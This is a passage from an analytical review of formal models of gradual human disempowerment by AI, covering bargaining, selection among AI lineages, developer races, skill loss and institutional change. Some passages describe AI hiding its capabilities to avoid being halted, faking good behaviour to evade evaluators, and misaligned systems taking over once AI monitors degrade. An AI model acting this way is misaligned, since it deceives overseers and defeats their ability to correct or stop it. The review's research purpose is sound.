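*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) applies bargaining theory directly to people and AI. It examines the hope that the two will keep benefiting each other because each needs the other.

In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets 1 − x. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. This payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, because extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

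AI makes people s times as productive, so they can live as well as before on a smaller share x of the resources. Setting 1 − e^(−sx) equal to 1 − e^(−1) gives sx = 1, so x = 1/s. If AI doubles human productivity, people need half the resources.

The AI's output is its capability, κ, multiplied by its share of the resources, as long as people get enough to sustain their work and institutions. If people get less than this minimum, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that output. θ therefore measures the AI's independence from people, from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

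Suppose the minimum share is 5% and s is 2. The AI is indifferent to people (alignment α = 0), and people cannot impose any cost on it if bargaining fails (γ = 0). An AI that keeps everything produces κθ. If it gives people a share x above the minimum, it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. People need half to live as well as before, so trade can keep them above the old level only while θ is below 0.5. Capability, κ, cancels out of this comparison, so an AI a hundred times more capable but equally dependent would accept the same deals.

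A θ below 0.5 makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. In bargaining theory, each side can count only on its disagreement point, which may be worse than life before AI. If cooperation ended, people could lose land, energy and materials to an AI that outbids them. Suppose this would halve their old payoff to 0.32. The table shows the deal under Nash's solution when both sides have equal bargaining power.

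| Independence of the AI (θ) | Limit on what the AI would give | Share people get | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 52% | 0.65 |
| **0.3** | 70% | 42% | 0.56 |
| **0.6** | 40% | 29% | 0.44 |
| **1** | 0% | No agreement | 0.32 |

With these numbers, people stay above the old level only while θ is below about 0.07. At θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.6, the agreement is peaceful, both sides prefer it to a breakdown, and no other division would be better for both. People are still worse off than before AI, because the bargain guarantees only that they do better than they would in a breakdown. If a breakdown did them no harm, their disagreement point would be the old level, and they would stay above it until θ reached 0.5. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them no worse off.

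At θ = 1, people add nothing to the AI's output, so an indifferent AI would share with them only under threat. γ is the loss people could cause if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output, and the AI would give up a share smaller than γ to avoid that loss. With s = 2, γ would have to be above 0.5 to keep people above the old level. A fixed ability to do damage gives people less leverage as the AI's output grows. If people could destroy 60 units, γ would be 0.6 for an AI that can produce 100 units but only 0.06 for one that can produce 1,000.

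The remaining possibility is that the AI cares about people. The weight it puts on their payoff instead of its own output is α, a number between 0 and 1. With θ = 1 and s = 2, α must be above 0.44 when capability is 1 and above about 0.99 when capability is 100. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units of the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 also depends on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value it places on more resources keeps growing relative to the value people place on them.

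Economic growth weakens the pessimistic result without removing it. If s reached 20, people would need only 5% of the resources, and trade could keep them above the old level until θ reached 0.95. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the required α would also level off below 1. But at θ = 1 an AI with no concern for people would still have no reason to leave them even a small share.

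### When each side is really many parties

Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as one party, which may overstate people's bargaining power. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. For example, a strike by every worker might stop an AI economy, but a single worker who refuses a low wage only loses the job to someone else.

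Competition among AI systems benefits people because the systems bid for human help. But no system bids more than that help is worth to it, so people's share still cannot exceed 1 − θ.

An average can also hide a division within humanity. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite making up 5% of the population controls something the AI needs, such as computer chips. The elite stays above its old level without any goodwill from the AI until θ is about 0.92, while everyone else already needs an α of 0.81 at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from the assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown.

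Powell describes a similar problem in the study of war. Some wars happen because factions inside a state cannot make binding deals with one another, and a model that treats the state as one player would predict peace. Likewise, a model that treats humanity as one bargaining party would leave out the problem in Critch's Production Web, where company boards drop their check-ins because they cannot agree to keep them.

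The AI side may not need goals of its own. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the group of people who control it, and α is how much they care about everybody else. The model then describes owners who no longer need workers, which resembles Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with states that live on oil revenue.

People acting together could stop the process early. In a two-period version of the model, they halt the development of more independent AI if the later bargain would be worse for them than the present one. This can be wasteful, because both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could commit to fair terms. In a worked example, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI is indifferent to people and in 86% when it cares about them more (α = 0.8). The more caring AI gives people such good terms in the first period that they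 have more to lose by continuing. The halts disappear once α exceeds about 0.995.

People can halt an AI at the right time only if they know how capable it has become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, even if it is aligned, as long as hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect. Halting might also be expensive once an economy depends on AI. The two-period example resembles Fearon's sudden shift in power, which provokes resistance. If people instead faced many small losses and an expensive halt, their position could be closer to that of the state that gives up one percentage point a year.

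### Selection among AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a model without bargaining. AI systems multiply through deployment, and behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common. Lo and Zhao ask when this process would favour AI that helps people.

The model follows lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. Each copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or spends a fraction of those resources helping people. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, and people choose which copies to restore.

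Suppose a failure happens in 5% of AI generations, helping slows a copy's normal growth by 10%, people restore only the copies that helped, and no copy can recover by itself. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure, while one that always helps survives but grows 10% more slowly in normal times. Long-run growth is fastest when half the copies in a lineage help, because the best share is the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of growth lost by helping. Helping works like insurance, and selection can favour it even if no copy cares about people or plans ahead.

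The insurance depends on people distinguishing helpful copies from unhelpful ones. If they restore both equally often, selection eliminates helping. AI as a whole might still benefit from a thriving human population, but a lineage that does nothing for people would get the same benefit without the effort of helping.

It also depends on how much the AI needs to be rescued. Let h be a lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. In the example, the share of copies that help falls to 0.5 − 0.95h, which reaches zero when h is about 0.53. Selection therefore stops favouring helpful AI once AI can repair itself about half as well as people can.

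Lo and Zhao derive part of this growing independence. A lineage can put resources into its own repair instead of into helping, and selection favours whichever use of those resources brings more recovery after a failure. When self-repair becomes the better use, the amount of helping that selection favours drops abruptly to zero.

Independence can also grow without any new technology, because a larger AI population must share a fixed amount of human help. If h starts at 0.1, about 40% of copies help. If the number of copies then grows sixfold, people can do only a sixth as much for each, h rises to 0.6, and selection favours no helping. This loss becomes permanent if AI systems can keep multiplying without human help.

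### Checking AI as a public good

Somebody also has to find out which AI systems were helpful. Lo and Zhao treat this as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. They assume that some people check how AI systems behave before restoring them, which takes effort, while others restore systems at random. If the benefits of well-behaved AI reach everyone equally, the people who check are always worse off than those who don't, and they become rarer.

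In the earlier example, checkers never make mistakes and AI cannot repair itself. If 80% of people check, selection favours a mix in which 38% of copies help. This share falls to 18% if 60% check, and to zero if fewer than about 49% do. But if checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can sustain itself once enough people do it, because more checking leads to more helpful AI, which makes checking more worthwhile.

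This part of the model is hard to take literally. Checkers become rarer because they have fewer descendants, and a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. A company can drop a costly check within months, so the argument is more plausible if the "people" are companies that copy their most profitable rivals. Lo and Zhao don't model companies, though they acknowledge that real organisations influence which AI systems spread. They also say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because the underlying numbers are hard to estimate.

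People could punish unhelpful AI as well as reward helpful AI, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one example, helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, faking good behaviour perfectly reduces it by 15%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Honest help spreads fastest only if the penalty for a bad evaluation is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, they do better by faking, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake.

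Even if some AI systems keep helping, they may not help enough for humanity to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions and different random failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. Early failures slowed the AI population and gave people time to grow in number, which made their help more valuable. Whether people survive in these simulations can therefore depend on the order of events, whereas Critch expected the Production Web to end the same way in any order.

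In the model, the danger comes from AI that can grow without people. An AI that cannot repair itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, because as people become fewer, they are less able to rescue the AI after a failure, and the AI population shrinks too.

### Selection among developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier evolutionary model, in which AI companies race for a large prize and tend to imitate whichever company is doing best. Careful companies spend resources on safety and work at normal speed, while careless ones work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

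Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 60% chance of disaster. If the race is short, the prize matters much more than profits along the way, so the table doesn't include those profits. Each number is a developer's average gain per round, on a scale where a careful developer who won alone would get 1. Developer A's gain comes first.

| | Developer B is careful | Developer B is careless |
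|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is careful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Developer A is careless** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Two careful developers share the prize equally. A careless developer always beats a careful one and gains 1.5, but keeps the gain only 40% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.6. Two careless developers average 0.3 each. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so careless development spreads as developers imitate the more successful ones.

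This conflict between individual and joint interest exists only for some levels of risk. If v is the speed of a careless developer, developers are jointly better off being careful when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/v. Imitation favours careful development only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though it makes the developers worse off. Below 33%, a rule forcing everyone to be careful would make the developers worse off, though this calculation excludes most of society. Adding more developers raises the upper threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners and wins.

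In a long race, the final prize matters less than steady earnings, so careful developers usually do better. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know whether the race is short or long before deciding what to do. A regulator who misjudges this could make matters worse.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 review, describes extensions of this model. In one, developers can make voluntary commitments to safety and face sanctions if they break them. In another, the conflict is much milder when some developers have far more connections and influence than others. The review also notes that developers in all these models are either safe or unsafe. The share of safe developers in an industry can therefore fall gradually, but no single developer can reduce its safety checks gradually.

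### Which models pass the four tests?

The table applies the four tests to the main model in each work.

| Model | Does it generate the change? | Does it work without a player who wants the end state? | Does it explain why nobody reverses the change? | Does it make a prediction that could fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fearon, bargaining over territory** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Mohseni, bargaining** | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
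| **Lo and Zhao** | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if people cannot organise checking | Partly |
| **Han and colleagues** | Yes | Yes | Only for a developer acting alone | Yes |

Mohseni's bargaining model fails the first test because it assumes that θ rises, from 0.1 to 1 in the paper's main illustration. Mohseni lists this growing independence, along with AI's growing bargaining power, among the things the paper has "assumed". The model therefore explains what happens to people as AI needs them less, but not why AI comes to need them less.

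Another result in the same paper does produce change. Suppose aligned AI systems leave people 20% of the resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and grow faster. AI monitors detect 80% of the misaligned systems and take half of their resources. At first the expected penalty is 40%, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. Once misaligned systems exceed half the population, the expected penalty falls below 20% and they take over.

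The second test is harder to judge. No player in Mohseni's bargaining model wants people to be poor, but the AI wants the resources that people use. The AI resembles the firms that cut back on their checks without wanting a dangerous industry, except that it ends up better off and they end up worse off. Lo and Zhao's model passes this test more clearly because it doesn't require anything in it to have goals.

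Lo and Zhao also come closest to deriving the loss of leverage. Growth in the AI population dilutes human help, and free riding reduces the checking that made helpfulness worthwhile. They still take as given AI's partial ability to repair itself and the productivity of investment in self-repair. If evolutionary games count as game theory, this model is strong evidence against the claim that no game can represent gradual structural failure. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to real institutions, since people in the model never pass a law or set up an agency to do the checking.

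None of the four models derives AI's growing independence from competition among the companies that build it, which Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, both treat as a main cause. A modeller could add this competition to the models by starting with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms, which automate too much because each bears only part of the cost, and letting every automated task raise θ for everyone. The terms workers can get would then worsen as a side effect of the firms' choices.

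Such a model would also be easier to test if it kept Mohseni's distinction between capability and independence. Without alignment, the limit on what people can get through trade depends on θ, not on the AI's capability. Researchers could track how much of the work of making chips, generating power and running data centres still requires people, and whether their pay falls as that share shrinks. Bargaining power is much harder to measure. If researchers estimated it only after seeing who got what, the model could fit almost any outcome.

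## Models of delegation and skill loss without strategic players

Lo and Zhao's model describes AI systems that gradually stop needing people. People can also become more dependent on AI, because they forget how to do work they no longer practise. Several researchers have described this loss mainly with equations instead of games. In these equations, people's skill and their use of AI affect each other and change according to fixed rules, without anyone planning ahead or bargaining.

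### How delegation and skill affect each other

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) tracks people's skill at some kind of work, H, and the share of that work they delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1.

Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term in the skill equation represents learning, and the second represents forgetting. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). α sets the overall speed of learning, and ε = 0.01 lets somebody with no skill start learning. Forgetting increases with the share of work people delegate and with their current skill, and β sets its speed.

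In the delegation equation, K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill, H. People delegate more while the AI is better than they are (K − H) and because others delegate. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and γ and δ set the strength of the two influences. The factor D(1 − D) slows change when hardly anyone delegates or nearly everyone does.

With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), people with a skill of 0.8 begin to lose it once they delegate more than about 25% of their work. At 10% delegation, practice adds 0.007 to skill per step and disuse removes 0.002, while at 50%, practice adds 0.004 and disuse removes 0.012. Social pressure can push people past the 25% threshold even when the AI is slightly worse than they are. With γ and δ both at 0.5, people who have a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their work will start to delegate more to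 any AI with a capability above 0.7.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing. If they start to delegate a little, they soon stop because the AI is worse than they are. In the other, people delegate everything and have no skill, so the AI always looks better. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. Once K reaches 1, the full-skill state is no longer stable.

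Removing the AI may not restore skill, because learning builds on existing skill. If ε were zero, people with no skill could never relearn the work. With ε at 0.01 they can, but Park and colleagues expect recovery to be so slow that the loss is practically irreversible. They give conflicting recovery times, with about 2,000 steps without AI to get from no skill to 0.5 in one passage and 77.8 in another. Solving the skill equation with D = 0 gives about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill takes about 146 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, so relearning isn't obviously slower than forgetting. The trap is due more to delegation than to slow relearning, since people will start delegating again if the AI returns while it is still better than they are.

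Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability (K). The simulation adds random variation, AI failures on 5% of steps and a 70% limit on how much of people's work the AI can do. Average final skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. A small improvement in AI can therefore cause a large loss of skill around K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold.

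The threshold depends on the initial levels of skill and delegation. These simulations begin with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1. When Park and colleagues instead started with skill at 0.95 and delegation at 0.02, they report that skill stayed close to 1 for every K below 1. An AI that causes severe skill loss in one population could therefore do little harm in another.

Park and colleagues estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests, such as the US medical licensing exam, by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. If test scores measured what AI can do in a job, many skills should already be collapsing.

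Delegation might also free time for other skills. In a version of the model with two skills, moving the freed time to the second skill slightly raises people's total skill. The benefit disappears when AI becomes good at both.

### Studies of students and doctors

Park and colleagues used several studies of real people to set the speed of forgetting. One of them, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another could also use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third used a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students performed 48% better during practice with the chatbot and 127%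 better with the tutor. But when the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the lower scores. It is weaker evidence of forgetting, because the students were still learning the material and those with the chatbot may never have acquired the skill. Park and colleagues treat the 17% as forgetting and use it to set β, although missed practice belongs in the learning term of their equation.

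Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who already had the skill, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

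This comparison is between patients who came before the AI arrived and patients who came after, so it was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The drop in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

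In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. In a published reply, three of the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

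A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

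When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. But some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

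### How little the data pin down

Park and colleagues estimate β from two numbers, the size of a loss and the time over which it occurred. The fall in the Polish study was 21% of the original rate. Over 12 weeks, this gives β = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 per week. Any other loss would have given a different β, so the calculation couldn't have contradicted the model. A single later measurement also can't show whether skill was falling steadily, levelling off or heading for collapse. Park and colleagues assume that the doctors used AI continuously, although the clinics repeatedly switched it off.

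A larger test uses 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for schoolchildren, covering 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. Each country's internet adoption stands in for delegation. With three parameters, the skill equation explains 94.6% of the variation in scores. Two simpler curves fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters, so the skill equation does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

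Internet adoption is a poor measure of delegation because a student can use the internet to avoid a problem or to learn how to solve it. The chatbot and the tutor in the Turkish experiment likewise had different effects. Schools, populations and economies also changed over those 19 years. More importantly, Park and colleagues took internet adoption as given, so this test did not use the delegation equation. The model has two stable states because skill and delegation affect each other, and the PISA scores can't show whether that feedback exists.

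Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

### Path dependence in one person's choices

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows more clearly where the two stable states come from. The model has one learner and no social pressure. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. The learner delegates more when the AI's work is better than their own, and less when it is worse.

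Skill decay alone doesn't create a trap. If the learner always delegates the same share p of tasks, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of decay. With Δ = 2, a novice and an expert who always delegate 30% of tasks both end up with a skill of 0.54.

If the learner adjusts to results, there are two possible outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. Suppose the learner and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. A learner who begins by delegating slightly less than a third of tasks ends up with full skill, while one who begins slightly above a third ends up with none. This is path dependence, because a small early difference leads to a large permanent one. With a better AI, less initial delegation is enough to cause complete skill loss. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold for the same learner falls below about 11%.

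Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse than if they had never used it, even if it helped at first. For a learner who avoids the trap, this difference shrinks towards zero. The result assumes that practice alone would eventually make the learner perfect, and so better than the AI. If AI stays better than any person at some task, handing over the task need not lower the quality of the work, but the person would still lose the skill needed to check that work.

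The two outcomes also appear in variants of the model. In one where the learner picks up something from reading the AI's answers, a learner in the low-skill state keeps some skill. Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data on real learners, but they explain how to test it. Researchers could record how much each person delegates and occasionally give everyone tasks to do without AI. If the model is right, the skill levels of people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge.

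### The missing juniors

A skill can also disappear because nobody new acquires it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with the experts who check AI's work. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine tasks alongside experienced colleagues. When AI does those tasks more cheaply, firms save money by no longer giving them to juniors, and the supply of future checkers dries up. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". With some of the symbols renamed, their equation is:

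Change in expertise = δE^γ(W + σM)^(1 − γ) − d × expertise

E is time spent on education, W is time spent on routine work, and M is time spent practising in simulations. σ measures how realistic the simulations are, from 0 to 1. γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ sets the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. (γ and δ have different meanings here than in the delegation equation.)

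Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so γ is 0.5. If firms cut juniors' routine work by three quarters and put nothing in its place, expertise eventually falls by half. If they cut all of it, expertise eventually disappears, however long people study. Simulations can replace the lost practice, but if σ is 0.5, replacing each lost hour of work takes two hours of simulation.

The decline this equation produces is reversible. New expertise depends on education and practice, not on how many experts already exist, so expertise would recover even from zero if juniors got their work back. Yet Catalini and colleagues also explain that juniors learn by watching which details experts attend to and which they ignore. If so, a long gap in training would leave juniors without experts to learn from, and recovery would be much harder than the equation implies.

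Catalini and colleagues then describe a problem that does involve strategy. Experts earn money by correcting AI's mistakes, and their corrections become training data that helps AI replace them. Experts as a group might be better off withholding this knowledge, but if one refuses the work, another will take it. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Checking AI may wear down the people who do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers use it to train later systems. They argue from earlier research and don't report a new experiment.

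*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Repeated crises draw experts away from long-term planning, until rebuilding that ability would cost more than the government is willing to spend. The simulations put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. These estimates come from a model of an imagined future and are not based on records of real governments.

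### Where these models fall short

Of the four tests, the skill models do well on generating change. Park and colleagues, like Huang and Vishnoi, derive both the loss of skill and the rise in delegation, although their main models hold the AI's capability fixed. Catalini and colleagues derive the loss of expertise from the falling cost of automation. In all of these models, the loss can occur without anyone wanting people to become helpless.

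These models are less successful at explaining why nobody reverses the change. People in Park and colleagues' model keep delegating because the AI is better and others delegate too, but an employer or a school could require them to practise. In simulations at K = 0.9, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and 40% raises it to 0.528. More frequent AI failures also help, because they force people to practise. The model can't explain why required practice would go unused, because it contains no employer who could order it and no rival who could profit by skipping it.

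The skill models make predictions that could be proven wrong, which is a strength. Park and colleagues predict a sudden drop in skill as AI improves and a slow recovery after people lose access to it. The Norwegian trial doesn't refute this, because Park and colleagues' equations also allow people who still have most of their skill to recover. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to find people who had lost most of a skill and measure that skill several times after they stopped using AI.

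### Adding skill to a repeated game

A game can represent this kind of loss if its payoffs depend on a state variable that past moves change. Take the two firms from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which each earn 3 a year if both keep their human reviewers and 1 if both cut them. Let S be the reviewers' skill, and suppose each firm earns 4S − 1 when both keep their reviewers, which is still 3 at S = 1. When S is below 0.5, each firm earns less than the 1 it would earn if both cut their reviewers, because it is paying people who miss too many errors.

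Suppose both firms have cut their reviewers. Skill, S, falls by a tenth each year without reviews, and would recover by 0.1 a year, up to 1, if reviews resumed. The firms value each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, and a regulator offers to enforce a permanent return to reviews. After 17 years, S is about 0.17. Accepting would cost the firms money for the first four years, but later gains would just make up for it. After 18 years, S is 0.15 and the later gains are too small. From then on, even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave both firms worse off, though their customers might still want one.

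Unlike the fixed payoffs, the skill variable therefore explains why an agreement that would have helped both firms stops being worth making. It also makes a grim trigger more dangerous, because neither firm has reviewers during a long punishment, and both lose the skill they would need to cooperate again.

If reviewers often change employers, S describes the whole industry. Rivals can then hire the experts a firm has paid to train, so each firm has a reason to train too few juniors, much as the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model have a reason to automate too much.

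Strategic players could also escape the trap. Huang and Vishnoi's learner chooses based only on whose work is better now, but a firm that foresaw the loss of skill might pay for regular practice without AI. Its decision would depend on how much it valued later profits and whether its rivals also paid for practice, and a game can represent both. How fast reviewers lose and regain their skill has to be measured. A firm could do this by planting known errors in the work its reviewers check and repeating the test every year.

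## Gradual institutional change and the limits of game theory

Political scientists argued about whether games can represent slow change long before anyone asked the question about AI. Many of them study institutions, such as parliaments and welfare programmes, as equilibria that last because nobody gains by departing from them alone. Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor complained in 1996 that this approach leads to a contradiction. If everyone is already doing the best they can, nobody within an institution has a reason to change it, and only an outside event such as a war can end it.

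Other social scientists shared this difficulty with game theorists. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) points out that, until recently, those who studied institutions generally treated them as fixed.

### How an equilibrium can undermine itself

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, accepted the complaint and tried to answer it within game theory. Their answer depends on what they call quasi-parameters, which are state variables that the players treat as fixed when they decide what to do, even though their own behaviour slowly changes them. Examples include wealth, knowledge and loyalty to a group.

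An institution reinforces itself if it changes the conditions it depends on so that it would survive in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if it narrows that range. People may behave the same way while the range narrows, so a long decline can look like stability until a crisis ends the institution.

Greif and Laitin illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round of cooperation makes the next one less rewarding. Suppose the two firms from the earlier example both keep their human reviewers and earn 3 each in the first year. The reviewers prevent accidents, so customers gradually stop worrying and pay less for checked work. As a result, each firm's profit falls by 0.1 a year. In any year, a firm that cuts its reviewers while the other keeps them earns 2 more than it would by keeping its own. If both cut, each earns 1. Each firm values next year's profit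 at 80% of this year's and will cut its reviewers for good if the other does.

If the firms assume that this year's payoffs will last, they keep their reviewers as long as doing so earns each firm at least 1.5. So they keep them for 16 years and both cut them in the seventeenth, even though each firm would still earn 1.4 if both kept them and only 1 if both cut them. If a recession made the firms value next year's profit at only 60% of this year's, they would still keep their reviewers in any of the first seven years, but would cut them if it came in the eighth year or later.

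If the firms foresee the decline, they never cooperate. In what would be the last year of cooperation, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both would cut a year earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. The model produces a long, quiet decline only because the players mistake a changing payoff for a fixed one. Greif and Laitin defend this assumption, arguing that games with fully informed, forward-looking players demand more knowledge and calculation than real people can manage. They also note that real people who foresee trouble can sometimes set up a new organisation to deal with it.

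Greif and Laitin use state pensions to show that an institution can also become harder to remove as its benefits shrink. A successful state pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children who would support them in old age. Each worker then has to support more pensioners, so the scheme becomes a worse deal, but pensioners also become a larger share of the voters, which makes the scheme harder to remove.

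### Venice and Genoa

Their main historical case compares two trading cities that relied on cooperation among powerful clans. Genoa became a self-governing commune around 1096, and its leading clans shared power through elected consuls. The two strongest clans kept the peace by deterrence. Each expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each was strong enough to stop it.

Peace allowed trade to grow, which made control of Genoa more valuable. The clans responded by fortifying their neighbourhoods, paying for supporters and teaching their members to avenge insults. From 1154, a threat from Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave them a reason to stay united. In 1164, civil wars in Germany distracted the emperor, and the threat fell back to its earlier level. Genoa had been at peace under those conditions before 1154, but now it fell into a long civil war. Greif and Laitin conclude that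 the years of cooperation had changed the city so much that deterrence between the clans no longer worked.

In 1194, under pressure from a later emperor, the clans agreed to hire an outsider, called a podestà, to run the city for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He could tip the balance against any clan that attacked another. His threat to resist a clan that seized power was believable because the city paid him at the end of his term, and such a clan would have had no reason to pay him. This restored peace for a time, but each clan still had to be ready for war. Families merged into larger groups called alberghi, which usually took the name of their strongest clan, and by the fifteenth century about 30 of these groups dominated the city. Commoners also became rich and organised enough to form their own faction. Eventually the podestà could no longer keep the balance.

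Venice's clans had also fought each other for centuries, over who would be doge, the city's ruler. Between the eleventh and twelfth centuries, they limited the doge's powers and began to choose him through a long series of committees, partly by lot. No family could have more than one member on a committee. All the important clans shared in the profits of government, so each had a reason to join the others against any clan that tried to seize power. Clans gained little by arming themselves or buying supporters, and their importance slowly declined. This made the arrangement more secure over time.

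Greif and Laitin's account of Genoa explains how the change arose and why no clan reversed it: a clan that disarmed alone would have been vulnerable to the others. Each clan wanted to rule the city, but the account does not require any of them to have wanted a ruinous war. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that it does not explain why the two cities initially adopted such different rules.

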